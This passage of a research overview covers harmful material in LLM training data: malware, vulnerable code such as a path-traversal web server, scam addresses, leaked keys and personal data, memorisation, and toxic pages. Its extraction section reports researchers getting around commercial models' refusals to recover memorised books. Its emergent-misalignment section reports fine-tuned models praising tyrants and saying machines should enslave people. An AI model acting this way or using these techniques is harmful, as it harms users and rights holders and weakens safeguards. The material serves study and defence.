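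Scanners also raise false alarms, for example on a harmless file that quotes malware to test an antivirus program. Sometimes the scan itself fails. On Hugging Face's forum, a user called silver complained that the site had marked 267 compressed text files as unsafe, each with an error about failing to write to a file. After a second scan, 27 were still marked.

The true amount of malware depends on how many of the flagged files were harmless and how many malicious files the scanner missed. Suppose that 80 per cent of the files Lozhkov and colleagues removed were malicious, and that the scanner caught 10 per cent of all the malicious files. The dataset would then have held about 476,000 malicious files, or 0.07 per cent of the total. If the scanner caught only 1 per cent, there would have been 4.8 million, or 0.7 per cent. These rates are invented, and without real ones the published figure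 is only a count of detections. The team also removed the detected files before training the StarCoder2 models, so any malware those models trained on was malware the scanner missed.

A third version of The Stack came out in 2026. Its training set has roughly 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, making it about nine times as large as the second version's. Hugging Face's documentation lists steps for detecting languages and licences, removing near-copies, filtering for quality and redacting personal data, but no malware scan, so the largest open code corpus now has no published malware count. The documentation warns that the dataset "may contain malicious code" and that models trained on it could be used to generate malware. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* also describes a larger, unfiltered version, with leaked credentials still in it, for people who want to do their own filtering.

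### Security writing

Lozhkov and colleagues left some of their training data unscanned: documentation, research papers, Wikipedia, mathematical web pages, a few small sets of exercises, and questions and answers from Stack Overflow. These sources supplied about 68 billion of the 913 billion distinct tokens available to their largest model. A scan would have found little in them anyway, because signatures written to detect programs do not match prose explanations of how to break into a server.

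Anyone counting security writing must first decide what to include. A typical vulnerability report names the affected version of a program, describes the input that triggers the flaw and gives the line of code that fixes it. An attacker can use the version and the input against anyone who has not updated, but a programmer, or a model that helps one, needs all three parts to recognise the mistake and correct it.

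Security companies publish indicators of compromise to help defenders. These are traces that reveal an intrusion, such as the address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Kocetkov and colleagues suggest that someone could prompt a code model with these indicators to produce a new harmful program, which would reduce the experience an attacker needs. They raise this as a risk but did not test it. How much of this material a developer should filter out depends on the drawbacks of filtering.

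### Known vulnerabilities in the code

Flawed code is easier to measure because programmers often record when they fix it. Git, the system that stores the history of most public code, gives each version of a file a fingerprint computed from its contents. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) looked up the fingerprints of files from The Stack v2 in World of Code, an archive of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public projects. It then searched for commits (recorded changes to a project) that replaced one of those versions with a newer one.

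A commit message usually describes the purpose of the change. If the message contained a word like "fix", "bug" or "error", Jahanshahi and Mockus counted the old version of the file as buggy. If it contained a CVE number, which identifies a known vulnerability in a public catalogue, they counted the old version as vulnerable. The method works across projects. If fifty projects contain copies of a flawed file and only one repairs it, that repair is enough to identify the other 49 copies as flawed.

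They applied this to the full dataset and to a smaller one, called "smol", from which Lozhkov and colleagues had removed near-copies and low-quality files. Each percentage in the results has a different base:

| Measure | Share of what | Full | Smol |
|---|---|---|---|
| File versions in the dataset | | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| A newer version exists | All file versions | 17.30% | 10.18% |
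| The newer version is a bug fix | Versions with a newer one | 17.31% | 14.36% |
| The fix mentions a CVE number | Versions with a bug fix | 2.36% | 1.88% |

The 2.36 per cent is therefore a share of the bug fixes. Reading it as a share of the dataset would give an estimate of about one file in 42 containing a known vulnerability, which is far too high.

The last two rows are also rough because they come from a sample of one commit in 128, and several commits can replace the same file version. Jahanshahi and Mockus say that readers can multiply the sample counts by 128, which gives about 97,000 vulnerable files in the smaller dataset. But they also searched that whole dataset and found 19,944 file versions whose later repairs mentioned 6,947 different CVE numbers. This complete count is the better figure, and amounts to 0.023 per cent of the file versions, or one in about 4,400.

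Those files were used in training, since Lozhkov and colleagues built the smaller dataset to train the two smaller StarCoder2 models. The fixes were often available before the team collected its code. Half of the commits that updated files in The Stack dated from June 2020 or earlier, and the team used a snapshot made in September 2023.

The count of 19,944 could be too high because a commit that fixes a vulnerability may also change a file that was never vulnerable, such as release notes. Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 randomly chosen commits that their search had labelled as bug fixes, and three were not clearly fixes. They report no similar check for the commits with CVE numbers.

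The count of 6,947 vulnerabilities includes only documented ones, and it probably misses more than it wrongly includes. The search misses any repair whose commit message leaves out the CVE number, any flaw that never received a number and any flaw that nobody has found. More than half of the files in the smaller dataset had no earlier or later version, so there was no repair to find. Most public code has never had a security review, and a student's abandoned web server may have many flaws that no catalogue lists.

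Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing each outdated file with its newest version before training, which could be automated. They acknowledge that updates sometimes introduce new bugs and that nobody had yet tested directly how flaws in a dataset affect the code a model writes.

### One flaw's route from a web page to a chatbot

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) follows a single flaw over 15 years. The flaw, called path traversal, occurs in a short piece of JavaScript that turns a computer into a simple web server. The program adds the file name a visitor requests to the path of its public folder and sends back whatever it finds there. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so if the public folder is /home/myapp and the visitor requests ../../etc/passwd, the program goes up two folders and sends a system file that lists the computer's user accounts.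 In some copies of the code, an attacker can also crash the server by requesting a file that never ends.

The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found was posted in 2010 on a GitHub service for sharing code snippets. In 2012 a commenter warned that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and found it safe. The argument started again in 2018, with the same outcome.

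The people who called it safe had probably tested it with a browser. Browsers remove the double dots from an address before sending it, and so does curl, a common command-line tool, unless the user tells it not to. The attack therefore appears to fail, but an attacker can use software that leaves the dots in place.

Meanwhile, a version of the code appeared in Mozilla's community documentation for developers in 2015 and stayed there until someone corrected it in 2022. Another version appeared late in 2015 on a Stack Overflow page that has since had more than 758,000 views. Several programming courses also taught the code.

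To find out how many projects had picked it up, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files with the telltale combination of functions and found them in 40,546 projects. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, marked 8,397 files as suspicious. The researchers managed to start 4,489 of these automatically, each in an isolated container with a secret file outside the public folder, and read the secret file over the network in 1,756 cases. Those cases are stronger evidence than a scanner's warning or a word in a commit message, because the attack worked in each one.

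It is also an undercount, because GitHub's search shows at most 1,000 results per query and many programs would not start without manual help. When the researchers manually started 30 popular projects that had failed to run, nine were vulnerable. They sent full reports to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw.

They then asked popular chatbots to write the same kind of server and attacked the results. They made each type of request ten times per chatbot, for a total of 80 programs per type. With a plain request, 76 of the 80 programs were vulnerable. When the researchers asked the chatbots to make their programs secure, 42 were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable. GPT-3.5 and one mode of Microsoft's Copilot never produced a secure version.

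Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the models learned the flaw from the many copies online. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The flawed program is the shortest way to write such a server, so a model could produce it without having seen this snippet. The requests also ruled out third-party libraries, some of which would have handled the file paths safely. A stronger test would train two models on datasets that are identical except that one contains the snippet and the other a corrected version. The chatbots tested are several generations old, so their failure rates may not apply to current ones.

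### Security flaws in generated code

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) made the best-known early measurement in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* They gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming situations and collected 1,689 programs. About 40 per cent were vulnerable, according to the summary in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023). Each situation gave Copilot an opportunity to introduce a weakness from a list of the 25 most dangerous types, so the figure does not apply to everything Copilot wrote.

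Tests from 2025 produced similar or worse rates on newer models:

- The security company Veracode, in its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found a security flaw in 45 per cent of the results. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws. It reported that newer and larger models wrote more code that worked, but not more code that was secure.
- Vero, Mündler and colleagues, in *BaxBench*, asked models to write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks. They tested each program with ordinary requests and then with real attacks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.
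- Zhao and colleagues, in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave coding agents 200 requests for new features in existing projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working code for 61 per cent of the requests and code that was both working and secure for 10.5 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues, whose result looks the worst of the three, chose requests for which human programmers had already written vulnerable code. Their test shows that agents often fail where people have failed, but not whether agents or people write safer code in general. Newer models may do better on all three tests.

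These percentages cannot be compared directly with those for the datasets. The dataset figure of one file in 4,400 includes only known vulnerabilities with a CVE number. About half the programs in some tests had a flaw, but the tests consist of tasks in which flaws are likely.

### Malicious addresses in generated code

An otherwise correct program can be dangerous because of a web address it contains. For example, a developer might ask for code that checks the price of a cryptocurrency, and the model might write a program that sends the request and the developer's account key to a site run by thieves.

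In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) measured how often models answer innocent programming requests with code that contains a malicious address. They started from databases of known scam sites and had a language model write such requests about whatever each site pretended to offer. They then gave the requests to four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The resulting code contained a malicious address in 4.24 per cent of cases.

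The researchers then selected 1,559 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.7 and 43.8 per cent of the answers were malicious, depending on the model. Those rates are high partly because the requests were chosen for having already produced malicious code. The figure of 4.24 per cent also comes from requests modelled on scams, so an ordinary developer would encounter malicious code much less often.

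This study links output to training data more closely than the tests of insecure code do, because a model with no web access is unlikely to produce the exact address of an obscure scam site unless that address, or something close to it, was in its training data. The model could still have guessed some addresses, since scammers choose names that sound like real services. Other addresses may have belonged to honest businesses when the crawler visited and changed hands later, in which case no filter could have caught them at the time.

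### Other reasons why models write insecure code

Training data is one of several reasons models write insecure code. In the path-traversal study, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 95 to 70 per cent when the researchers asked the chatbots for a secure server at the start, and to 52.5 per cent when they asked for a repair afterwards. The chatbots' training was the same in each case, so at least some of them had learned enough to write the safe version but did not do so unless asked. Pretraining rewards the most likely continuation, and the most common way to write a small web server may well be insecure.

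Post-training can also favour insecure code. Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes tests, and most of these tests check whether the program works. The flawed web server passes any test that requests an ordinary file. It fails only if the tests include a request with double dots. A developer who wanted secure code would have to write thousands of such hostile tests.

Sometimes the model does not have enough information to determine whether a function needs to check its input. That depends on where the input comes from, which may be set in a part of the project that the model has not read. Programmers also miss necessary checks when they take a function written for trusted data and reuse it on untrusted data.

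Flaws in model-written code can also return to the training data. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a 2025 crawl of GitHub includes a substantial amount of code that models wrote or helped to write. If developers publish insecure code from a chatbot, the next model will train on it. This effect would be hard to separate from the older problem of people copying each other's mistakes.

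Repairing the known flaws in a corpus is easy enough to be worth doing, but the evidence does not suggest that this alone would make generated code secure. Asking models for secure code, testing for it and rewarding it also address the problem, and the path-traversal results suggest that just asking can help considerably.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Training on insecure code can also affect a model's behaviour outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions selected by the researchers, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, with examples including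 praise for tyrants, dangerous advice and claims that machines should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant giving harmful code to users who had not asked for it. One explanation is that fine-tuning made the model more like the sort of character who would do that, and so the model also took on that character's other habits.

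Other researchers have reproduced the effect using fine-tuning data that contains no code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

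*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model. In pretraining text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The paper also reports that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

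All of these experiments are about fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues used a small set of examples in which the assistant always answered with insecure code. In pretraining data, insecure files, most of them written without harmful intent, are scattered among hundreds of millions of others, alongside repaired versions and arguments about whether the code is safe. The results give companies a good reason to check the code they use for fine-tuning, but they do not show that insecure code in a web corpus makes a model malicious. Fine-tuning on insecure code that users had asked for did not have this effect, which suggests that context matters more than the flaws do.

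## How does confidential material get into the training data, and can it be extracted?

A web crawler collects only what a server will send to anyone who requests it, so confidential material enters a web corpus because somebody has already put it on a public page, usually by mistake. A model trained on malware or insecure code may learn to write similar programs, but the concern with a password or passport number is that the model will reproduce that exact string.

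### How private material becomes public

Many exposed secrets are API keys, strings that a program sends to an online service to prove who it is working for. A developer who wants a web page to add visitors to a mailing list might paste the mailing service's key into the page's code. Visitors don't see the key, but their browsers receive it, and so does a crawler. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found working keys in the public web pages of a national energy company and of a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system.

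Programmers also leave keys in public code. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands of new credentials leaking every day. Deleting a key from a file does not remove it from the project's history, because Git keeps the file's earlier versions.

Documents spread when people repost them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found a military document showing a US social security number in a dataset of images from the web. A social media account in the same person's name had posted it, but the dataset included a copy from a separate image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would have made no difference. In another case they describe, someone found their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B, an older image dataset. One of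 its builders replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

Archives can also keep pages that their owners later correct or withdraw. Demir and colleagues found that exposed keys stayed online for an average of 12 months, long enough for several crawls. After they warned the owners, about half of the keys disappeared from the websites within two weeks, but only about a quarter stopped working. If an owner removes a key without revoking it, anyone who finds an old copy of the page can still use it.

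Training data can include secrets that were never on a public page. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found real API keys in the prompts that programmers had typed into chatbots. Such keys can enter the training data if a company trains on its users' conversations, or on private code that its tools have uploaded.

### Truffle Security's scan of Common Crawl

The best-known count of exposed keys comes from *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025), which describes a scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 snapshot, 400 terabytes of compressed data from 2.67 billion pages. Leon works for Truffle Security, which develops TruffleHog, the scanner he used, and so has an interest in showing that exposed secrets are common. Despite the title, he did not examine DeepSeek's own training data, which is not public.

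TruffleHog searches for strings in the formats that particular services use for their credentials, and then tests whether each one still works. Leon counted only those that did, and found 11,908 keys and passwords. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about 0.1 per cent of the snapshot. (Any report that puts the number of pages at 2.76 billion is mistaken, since the snapshot did not contain that many.)

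The number of pages containing secrets mostly reflects copying, because websites reuse keys. Each secret appeared on about 230 pages on average, and Leon found 63 per cent of them on more than one page. One key, for the service WalkScore, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

Demir and colleagues object that the scan does not separate private credentials from working keys that are safe to publish, and so probably overstates the danger. They also point out that it misses keys in files that a page loads after the initial response. Their study covered the home pages of about 10 million websites, including those files, and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services that an attacker could seriously misuse.

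A key that is safe to publish can also become unsafe later. For years Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were not secret. It then let the same keys access Gemini, its AI service, once a project's owner had switched Gemini on. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports finding 2,863 working keys of this kind in Common Crawl's November 2025 snapshot. A stranger could use them to access the owners' uploaded files. A filter that ran when the crawler first copied those pages would have had no reason to remove the keys.

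### How many secrets reach the training text

Leon scanned the raw responses from web servers, including code that visitors never see. He describes keys in HTML forms and in JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A corpus of web text leaves out much of this code. For example, FineWeb's extraction program usually discards a key in a script or a form field, and the rule against curly brackets removes many of the pages that still display JavaScript.

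Demir and colleagues found 84 per cent of exposures in JavaScript files, 8 per cent in HTML and 7 per cent in JSON, a format for exchanging data. The key appeared in the initial HTML response, the part that Common Crawl saves, in only 478 cases, or about 5 per cent. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that the security company Intruder searched the JavaScript of about 5 million web applications in December 2025 and found around 42,000 exposed tokens. That is several times as many as Leon found in 2.67 billion pages, although the two scans looked for different types of secret.

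Leon's result therefore does not show that the training data of LLMs contains 11,908 working secrets. The keys most likely to survive text extraction are those visible on the page, such as in a tutorial's sample code or a configuration file pasted into a forum. Running the same scanner over the finished text of a corpus would give a much better estimate.

Some secrets do get into the training data. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) identified secret keys, email addresses and phone numbers in Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models. Collections of source code are more likely to contain secrets than web text because they keep whole files, including the lines where programmers store keys.

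Contact details are far more common than working keys. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that The Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 307,000 North American phone numbers. They searched for strings that looked like these details, checked samples by hand and reduced their counts to allow for false alarms. Many are presumably business contacts that their owners wanted people to find.

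Leon also worries that a model trained on many programs with keys written into them may recommend the same bad practice to programmers, even if it never reproduces anyone's secret. A model can learn this habit from expired or invented keys just as well as from working ones, so the harm depends more on how much such code the corpus contains than on how many keys are live or whether text can be extracted.

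### Identity documents in an image dataset

Hong and colleagues examined more sensitive material than contact details in their audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its builders took the image links from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. Developers use such datasets for models that handle images, so the audit is evidence of what large-scale crawling picks up, but only indirect evidence of what is in the text used to train LLMs. A text corpus built from the same pages might include the caption of a photograph of a card, but not the number printed on the card.

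The researchers downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, 12.8 million samples, in April 2025. They used software to read text in the images, and flagged possible personal information with keyword searches and Presidio, a Microsoft detection tool. Presidio raised many false alarms, so they checked the flagged images themselves before counting any. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and one of the passports belonged to a child.

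The researchers estimated that CommonPool contains about 168,000 résumés of real people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They scaled this up from a sample, in which a keyword search gave 3,634 images that they could download. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The researchers confirmed that 168 described real people by finding an online profile or news article that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. The estimate is low because the search missed some résumés and not everybody has a public profile.

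Most of the confirmed résumés included a phone number, an email address and a physical address. Some listed a disability, a criminal record or a government identity number. Others contained details about other people, such as referees' contact information and children's dates of birth. People may have published their résumés willingly to find work, but that does not mean they agreed to any other use.

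CommonPool's builders tried to protect privacy by running a face detector over the images and supplying the position of each face so that the download program could blur it. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 random samples. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and the researchers confirmed human faces in 854 of them. That implies at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset. Most of the missed faces were very small, which makes the people harder to identify, but some images were clear and showed a full name. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn off the blurring.

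CommonPool also shows that material can stay in a dataset after people withdraw access to the original. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the image links in the sample no longer worked, although all of them worked when the dataset was built in 2023. Some websites had shut down, and others had started to refuse crawlers. New users cannot download those images, but the captions are still in the dataset, and earlier users may have kept the pictures. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2 million times.

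### What counts as extraction

A secret in a training corpus endangers its owner only if someone can get it out, either from the corpus itself or from a model. Training text is extractably memorised if someone can prompt a model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what the model has stored, from extraction, which concerns what it outputs, so a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

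*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out the usual test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. If the model picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, the chance that it reproduces the passage in one attempt is

P = p(z₅₁ | z₁, …, z₅₀) × p(z₅₂ | z₁, …, z₅₁) × … × p(z₁₀₀ | z₁, …, z₉₉)

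where zₜ is the token at position t. If each of the 50 probabilities is 0.99, the model reproduces the passage about 61 per cent of the time. With 0.9 for each token, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, although someone who tried a thousand times would almost certainly succeed. With 0.5 for each token, it is less than one in a thousand trillion.

Researchers treat a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as strong evidence of memorisation because a model that has merely learned good English will hardly ever produce that many matching tokens in a row, unless the text is predictable, such as a standard licence. A match of five words could easily be a coincidence. The test can also miss memorisation, because a single changed word counts as a failure.

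Someone who has the training document can supply its exact words, but an outsider looking for a secret usually cannot. The test is therefore a better measure of what a model has stored than of what an outsider could find.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

A model can lower its loss on ordinary prose by learning general patterns of language. No such pattern predicts a random API key, so the model can lower its loss on a key only by storing it. A key of 40 random hexadecimal characters has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, so a model that reproduces one did not guess it.

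Repetition makes this storage likely, because each copy raises the probabilities of the same tokens. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* cites 2022 research showing that models reproduce repeated sequences disproportionately often. The paper argues that even a random key is at risk if it recurs across projects or sits next to distinctive text, such as its service's name. If it survived text extraction, a key shared by thousands of websites would be a much better candidate for memorisation than a private key that appears once in an obscure file.

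Larger models memorise more. Subramani and colleagues tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile, on 483 hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded the item in the original document. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent of the items exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6 per cent. For email addresses alone, the rate rose from 2.3 to 19.6 per cent. The rate for phone numbers stayed below 5 per cent at every size.

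A longer prompt makes extraction more accurate because it identifies the original document more precisely. When Subramani and colleagues shortened the preceding text to 40, 20 and then 10 tokens, the models' answers became less accurate. Even with 10 tokens, the largest model's answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to the true item, on a scale where 1 is an exact copy.

### Telling a leak from a guess

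Some apparent leaks are guesses. If a document mentions Maria Rossi and her employer's website, a model can guess her email address without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such guessing in 32 languages, using three models trained on a public corpus. The largest model reproduced 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers when given the text that preceded them.

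Most of these successes depended on clues in the prompt. On average, 90 per cent of a correctly reproduced email address already appeared in the prompt in some form, compared with 50 per cent of an incorrect one. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases with few such clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

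This is a good reason to distrust the higher rates that Subramani and colleagues report, since they did not control for such clues. But it does not show that the models had memorised almost nothing. Many email addresses contain their owners' names, and a model may have memorised such an address even when it could also have guessed it. Excluding those cases removes some real memorisation along with the guesses. The two studies also used different models and corpora, which could explain part of the difference in rates.

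*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using prompts that name nobody. It tested GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data includes internal emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator published during an investigation. Given 5,000 prompts, the model produced an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in those emails. Checking the addresses against the training data was essential because models readily invent ones that look real. A few of the matches may still have been lucky guesses, since company addresses follow a pattern.

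### Extraction from commercial models

Researchers have been extracting training text from LLMs since at least 2021, when Carlini and colleagues obtained hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive (*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got past ChatGPT's safety training and recovered text it had memorised, including personal information. Their result showed that training a model to behave as an assistant does not reliably prevent others from extracting its training data.

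The largest amounts of text that researchers have extracted from language models come from books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the original nearly word for word. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered from each model in a single run, and whether they first had to get around the model's refusals. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

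| Model | Share of the book recovered | Refusals to get around |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, chosen mainly because another model was known to have memorised them. They recovered much less of most of the books than of Harry Potter, and most attempts produced no more than 10 per cent of the text. When they checked again in December 2025, their method still worked on some of the systems. All four models have since had successors, and these results may not hold for the newer models.

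A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, once fine-tuned on an author's books, reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of the text of other books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper argues that the measurement is invalid because it counts any run of five matching words and pools the matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. With that much text, a good writer of English would match many short phrases by chance. Cooper adds that the prompts may have revealed some of the wording, and that the researchers did not repeat the procedure on books the models could not have seen.

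Cooper co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which uses a rival measure, and so is not a neutral critic. But the objection about five-word matches follows from simple probability, and the missing comparison would be easy to run. Cooper also accepts that some of the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose a lot of memorised text.

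These experiments show that commercial models can store very long passages and that safety training doesn't reliably stop models from reproducing them. The experiments are weaker evidence that confidential material can be extracted. A bestselling novel probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in quotations, while a leaked medical record may appear once. Someone trying to extract the novel also knows how it begins and can check the result against a printed copy. Someone looking for an unknown password has neither advantage, and would have to test each candidate to learn whether it was real.

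### Deduplication, redaction and output filters

Because repetition encourages memorisation, removing duplicates from a corpus protects privacy as well as saving computing power. But the usual programs compare whole pages. If thousands of websites contain the same key in otherwise different text, the programs will keep every copy of the key. Copies of a page from different crawl snapshots can also remain, as they do in FineWeb. Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything, which a model can sometimes memorise.

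Redaction replaces private details with placeholders before training, as FineWeb's builders did with email and IP addresses. Dolma's builders also filtered personal information, but *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* found email addresses, phone numbers and keys in the dataset. According to Subramani and colleagues, redaction programs for large corpora mostly look for fixed patterns of characters because tools that judge context with a language model or similar software are too slow. Pattern matching can find a phone number but not a sentence that reveals a named person's illness.

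Pattern matching also removes harmless text. Subramani and colleagues' main phone detector was right about only a fifth or so of the strings it flagged in The Pile. One of its mistakes was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store in a standard variable. Demir and colleagues found 1.9 million strings that looked like GitHub credentials, of which 119 worked. Deleting random identifiers from a corpus probably won't make the model worse, but deleting a mathematical constant from thousands of programs could teach it to write incorrect code.

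Researchers also disagree about what happens to the details that redaction misses. Subramani and colleagues cite work suggesting that better filtering also reduces memorisation of those details. Hong and colleagues cite work suggesting that removing some personal information may lead a model to memorise what remains. If so, counting the items a developer has redacted will overstate the gain in privacy. In a 2023 study summarised by Luo and colleagues, models still leaked personal information after redaction and after training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a model.

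Output filters check an answer after the model generates it, and can block one that contains a credit card number, for example, or matches a protected text. A filter that looks for exact matches may miss a passage with a few altered words, and it can only check for texts that the developer knows to protect. Filtering also leaves the memorised text in the model. People who download an open model can run it without the filter, and Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public service.

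However, an LLM is rarely the easiest place to find a secret that is on a public web page. Leon found thousands of working keys by running a free program over an archive that anyone can download. Extraction from a model adds more risk when the training text was never public, such as users' conversations and private code.

The owner of an exposed key can also revoke it, which makes every copy useless, including any inside a model. Truffle Security worked with service providers to revoke or replace several thousand of the keys it had found. Nobody can revoke a date of birth or a medical history, so developers who want to be sure a model won't reveal such details have to keep them out of its training data.

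## How much misinformation and hateful text is in the training data, and do models repeat it?

Researchers can trace a leaked key to the training corpus by searching for the same string, but that search fails when a model rewords a false claim or an insult. Hateful and misleading text is also harder to count than keys, because software can test whether a key works, while whether a page is hateful or misleading depends on how the writer uses the words. The same racist slogan can appear on a page that promotes it and in a news report about a trial.

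### Three million pages, sorted by intent

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft made this distinction in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). They labelled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb as "toxic", "topical" or "safe" in each of five categories of harm. A toxic page promotes the harm, a topical page discusses it, and a safe page does neither. Under illegal activities, for example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic and an IBM article on ethical hacking is topical. Misinformation falls under "ideological harm", along with pseudoscience and political radicalisation. A BBC article on why some people believe the Earth is flat is topical in that category.

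GPT-4o did the labelling, following a long prompt that contained the definitions and some examples.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
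| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A page can be toxic in several categories, so the separate rows add up to more than the total.

Sexual material makes up about half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl but much less of those in C4 and FineWeb. This is expected, since C4's makers rejected pages containing "bad words" and FineWeb's makers blocked adult sites. But the share of pages that promote ideological harm is about three times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues point out that quality filters remove many shopping pages, which leaves a higher proportion of news, health and other articles. That would probably raise the share of misleading articles too, because filters that select for well-formed prose can keep well-written falsehoods.

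If toxic pages are about as long as other pages, FineWeb contains about 585 billion toxic tokens (3.9 per cent of 15 trillion), more than three times the size of C4. Only a small part of this is misinformation. Misinformation and bias together make up 46 per cent of the toxic ideological pages across the three corpora. If that share holds for FineWeb, they would be just under 0.3 per cent of all its pages. That figure leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date on a recipe site, because they don't promote anything harmful. The study also covers only English.

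### Precision, recall and wrongly flagged pages

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are bad, and recall is the share of bad pages that the detector flags. A detector that flags every page has perfect recall but very low precision.

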